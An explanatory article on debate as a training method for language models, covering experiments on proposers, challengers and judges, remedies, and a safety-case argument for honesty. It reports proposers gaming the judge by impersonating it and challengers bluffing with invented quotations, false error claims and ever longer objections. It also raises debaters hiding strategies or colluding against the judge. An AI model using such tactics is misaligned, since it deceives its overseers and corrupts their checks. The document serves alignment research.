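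Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are right. Early in training, the judge accepts 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so its accuracy is 80% and its MCC is 0.52. Later, after the proposer has learned to be more convincing, the judge accepts 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones. Its accuracy falls only to 72%, but its MCC falls to 0.20 because it now accepts almost every answer.

In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a challenger and stayed level for much longer with one.

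### What the unchallenged model learned

Without a challenger, the proposer learned to add comments that appeared to come from the judge, or from a challenger that had found nothing wrong. It did this in about 90% of its answers when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. It also used authoritative language, skipped steps and sometimes declared that the problem itself was flawed. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

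In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, and got 128. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the older letters, so the right answer is 704. The proposer called the problem an "Easy win" and wrote that "Bob can't find flaws", referring to the challenger, although this run had no challenger. The judge repeated the proposer's argument and accepted it.

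With a challenger, the proposer didn't learn to impersonate the judge, but it still took shortcuts. In one debate, it showed that a certain sum couldn't be below about 3.62, then assumed that the sum could equal that value. The challenger pointed out that, at that value, an equation that needed three positive solutions has only one real solution. The judge confirmed this and rejected the answer.

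Tricks like impersonation can easily spread to new problems. When the judge supplied the rewards, the model earned almost as much reward on new problems as on its training problems. The gap was much larger when the rewards came from the true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weakness in the judge may be the same on every question, while a given piece of mathematics helps with only some. If so, a few problems where a trick works could affect how the model answers many others.

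They also tried two ways to protect the judge without a challenger, but neither was a substitute for one, at least on these problems. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, and making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered accuracy.

### Weaker judges and dishonest debaters

Rebuttals made no measurable difference in the untrained debates described earlier, and they didn't help the standard judge in preliminary training runs. They did help a weakened judge, which Kenton and colleagues created by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, the proposer became most accurate when it could reply to the challenger's objection, less accurate when the challenger had the last word, and least accurate without a challenger. When it could reply, it became nearly as accurate as under the standard judge.

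To test whether training could overcome dishonest instructions, Kenton and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they told the proposer to give a wrong answer that would convince the judge. At first it complied, sometimes clumsily, once writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, eventually reaching about the same peak accuracy as a proposer with normal instructions. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than hiding a mistake.

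This happened without a challenger too, so the reward seems to have corrected the dishonesty, while the debate mainly kept the judge reliable. An instruction is also easier to override than a dishonest habit from earlier training, and Kenton and colleagues left such habits for later work.

When Kenton and colleagues told the challenger to mislead the weakened judge, it claimed to find arithmetic errors that did not exist. Training did not correct this, because the judge believed the false claims.

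A final experiment used the true answers to train only the challenger, on solutions from a fixed proposer. In one version, the challenger earned rewards for correctly saying whether the solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, it earned rewards when the judge reached the right verdict, and it improved only slowly. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but the challenger could evidently recognise errors that it struggled to get the judge to act on.

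One reason may be that the judge had to rule on the final answer. A bad step doesn't prove the answer wrong, so the judge had to solve the rest of the problem to be sure. The judge may also have changed its verdict too rarely, or voted too erratically for the challenger to learn from its votes.

### Why the challenger learns to mislead

The challenger earns more whenever the judge rejects an answer, whether or not the answer is wrong. Suppose the proposer is right and would get seven of the judge's eight votes. A challenger that agrees earns 0.125, but one that changes two votes with a baseless objection earns 0.375, so training on this reward teaches the challenger to object to everything.

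This happened in the runs by Kenton and colleagues. The challenger often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. It made the same kinds of objection whether it was instructed to be honest or to attack. Some objections identified steps the proposer had skipped. Others were quibbles about wording, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex, and these won a few votes but seldom a majority. With the weakened judge, the challenger mostly bluffed, inventing quotations or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question.

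Length was the most damaging tactic. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the challenger wrote longer and longer objections until it won nearly every debate. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. Even with the limit, the challenger used bold type and capital letters and told the judge that the solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a smaller experiment from the same year, which used Qwen3-30B for both debaters, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the weaker judge, and easier competition problems. The proposer's answers improved more than they did without a challenger. But the judge rejected correct solutions increasingly often, because the challenger had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. When the challenger had two turns, it learned to say the solution looked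 correct in the first and attack it in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge was misled more slowly.

A proposer can improve even when the judge treats it unfairly. Suppose the challenger gets the judge to reject 80% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. A right answer still gets an average reward of 0.20, compared with 0.05 for a wrong one, so the proposer does better by being right. The reward stops being useful when the judge rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate, which is presumably close to what happened in the runs without a word limit.

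Kenton and colleagues accept that the challenger may lie. They compare it to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible for a client, guilty or not. After training, the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer, so the challenger's conduct matters only if it makes that answer worse.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, someone who wants to use debates after training to check individual answers would get a challenger that never concedes. Second, the proposer and the challenger are the same model. Kenton and colleagues worry that a model rewarded for cheating on tests could come to cheat more generally. Similarly, rewarding the model for bluffing as a challenger might affect how it answers questions, though their experiment didn't measure this.

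### Why one judge held up better than the other

Both experiments found that debate improved the proposer's answers and taught the challenger to mislead. They differ on whether the judge stayed reliable.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the easier problems, so the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words) to leave room for improvement. The problems Kenton's team used were hard enough that both debaters still had a lot to learn. This is plausible, because a challenger facing mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find and can win only by inventing some.

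But the judge and the length of the objections probably mattered too. Kenton's weakened judge was also fooled by bluffs, even with the same hard problems and a word limit on the challenger. The standard judge failed without a word limit. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so a developer shouldn't assume that harder problems alone will keep the judge reliable.

### A cheaper way to test the rules

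Training runs are expensive, so a developer may want to compare several sets of rules before starting one. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate training, imitated training by generating many attempts and choosing the ones that did best with the judge. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 objections to each solution and, in some versions, 20 rebuttals to each objection. A weaker judge then scored every combination.

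Selecting the best of n attempts acts as a substitute for training, and a larger n stands for more of it. If k is an attempt's rank among N, counting from the worst, the chance of selecting it is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

The top attempt out of 50 has a 2% chance of being selected if n is 1 and an 18% chance if n is 10. To include the challenger, Arcadia Alignment calculated how each solution would score against the objections the challenger would select, then used those scores to select among the solutions.

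In a made-up example, a right solution scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 against three objections, and a wrong one scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The wrong solution has the higher average, 0.63 to 0.57, but the right one scores higher when each faces its strongest objection, 0.5 to 0.1. Selecting the strongest objection should therefore help.

Arcadia Alignment tried this on 28 questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both debaters:

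| Task | No challenger | Adding a challenger | Adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | More selection made the answers worse | Helped | Helped further |
| Visual puzzles | More selection made the answers better | Helped | Helped further |
| Proofs in Lean, a proof checker | The judge was open to hacking | Helped | Hurt |

When the proposer got as much extra thinking as the debate used, it did worse than the debate on programming and puzzles but better on the proofs.

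Selecting the challenger's best objections made no measurable difference to the accuracy of the solutions on any of the three tasks, and neither did selecting rebuttals. There were too few questions to detect a small benefit, and selecting from ten attempts may not have been enough to produce one.

In one programming example, selection rewarded a miscalculation that persuaded the judge. The program had to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point in a star-shaped network. For a centre with two points attached, the answer is 5, but the program's formula gives 6. One objection contained a miscalculation that also gave 6, so the formula appeared to work for this case, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. Another contained a miscalculation that gave 4, which was presented as a counterexample, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The formula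 does fail, so the winning objection reached the right conclusion from a wrong number.

A follow-up comment on the study compares two ways to use extra objections. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary objections helped a lot, while picking the objection that hurt the proposer most added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Averaging is therefore the better default, especially since it also reduces the effect of a single lucky bluff.

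In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found instead that a challenger that didn't learn alongside the proposer was no better than no challenger, and they conclude that the two must train together. The most likely explanation for the difference is that a proposer in real training has time to learn tricks that work on a fixed challenger across many questions. Arcadia Alignment chose among attempts at one question at a time, so their proposer couldn't learn such tricks. It makes sense to start with an untrained challenger, because it takes less compute and hasn't learned to bluff, and to train it only if the proposer starts getting wrong answers past it.

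### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What it prevents | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit on objections | Winning by length | Less room to explain a subtle error | Kept training stable in Kenton's main runs |
| Penalty for baseless objections | Bluffing without risk | Someone must decide which objections are baseless | Untested in these experiments |
| Simultaneous closing turns | Attacking after the other side has finished | Neither side can answer a new point | Untested in these experiments |
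| Right of reply for the proposer | Bluffs going unanswered | More computation, and another chance to mislead | Helped a weak judge, with mixed results across tasks |

A word limit is the only one of these with good evidence from full training. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and found similar accuracy with each, although the challenger was more aggressive at 150. The limit applied only to what the judge saw, so the challenger could still think at length. But some real errors take more than 150 words to explain, so a challenger under this limit may learn to prefer errors that are easy to describe. A developer should test the limit on the kinds of errors she most wants to catch.

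Penalising baseless objections directly reduces the challenger's incentive to bluff. If a baseless objection gains the challenger 0.25 on average and the judge recognises it half the time, a penalty above 0.5 makes bluffing unprofitable. But the judge will also mistake some real objections for baseless ones. If this happens a quarter of the time for errors that are hard to explain, the expected penalty for raising one is at least 0.125. If raising such an error gains the challenger only 0.1 on average, the challenger does better by saying nothing.

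If the developer knows the true answers to a few of the training questions, she can apply the penalty only to those, without telling the challenger which ones. She then doesn't have to rely on the judge to recognise a bluff. If she knows one answer in ten, the penalty has to be more than 2.5 to outweigh a gain of 0.25. Rare but very large penalties can make training unstable, so it would be better to know more of the answers.

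If both sides gave their closing turns simultaneously, the challenger couldn't agree first and then attack when the proposer can no longer answer. The judge would also have to ignore any objection that first appears in a closing turn. Otherwise the challenger could save its bluff for its closing turn, and the proposer still couldn't reply.

A right of reply deals with the same problem more simply. In one debate with the weakened judge, the challenger asked the judge to look closely at a calculation without saying what was wrong with it. The proposer explained why the calculation was correct, and the judge accepted the answer. But the proposer also learned in training to write in capitals and to accuse the challenger of misrepresentation. On Arcadia Alignment's proofs, the rebuttals persuaded the judge to accept more answers while accuracy fell, so a developer should test a right of reply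 before relying on it.

In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, allowing the debate to end in a draw worked no better than having no challenger, even though the challenger no longer had to attack a good answer.

Whichever remedy the developer uses, she should repeat the trial run on checked answers as training goes on, using questions she has kept out of it. She can't detect a problem from the challenger's share of wins alone, because it can stay level while both debaters learn new tricks, or rise because the challenger has become better at finding real mistakes.

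### From accurate verdicts to an honest model

Even if the judge's verdicts are accurate throughout training, the model may not be honest afterwards. The 2025 safety case sketch from UK AISI sets out what else has to be true. It defines honesty as giving correct answers, and its argument has four parts:

1. Training has reached a point where neither debater could do much better by playing differently.
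2. At that point, the model gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Its error rate stays low while people are using it.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to a disaster.

The first part is hard to establish because a model could avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep it hidden from people. Kenton and colleagues found that their debaters had stopped improving against each other about 40% of the way through training. This suggests that training had settled, but not that the debaters had tried every strategy. UK AISI suggests training the challenger further while keeping the proposer fixed, and checking whether the proposer's reward drops. It also lists several ideas for examining the model's internal workings, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee.

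The debaters also have to try to beat each other rather than cooperate to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues therefore plan to start with a model that isn't yet inclined to cooperate this way and to train it so that it gains nothing by cooperating.

Training that continues while the model is in use would also rely on debates about its work. For a finished research paper, UK AISI proposes training a separate copy of the model to check the paper, then holding several debates about whether the paper contains untrue claims, and using the paper only if it passes them all. UK AISI acknowledges that these debates might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading, and a model that makes such claims could still count as honest under the sketch's definition.
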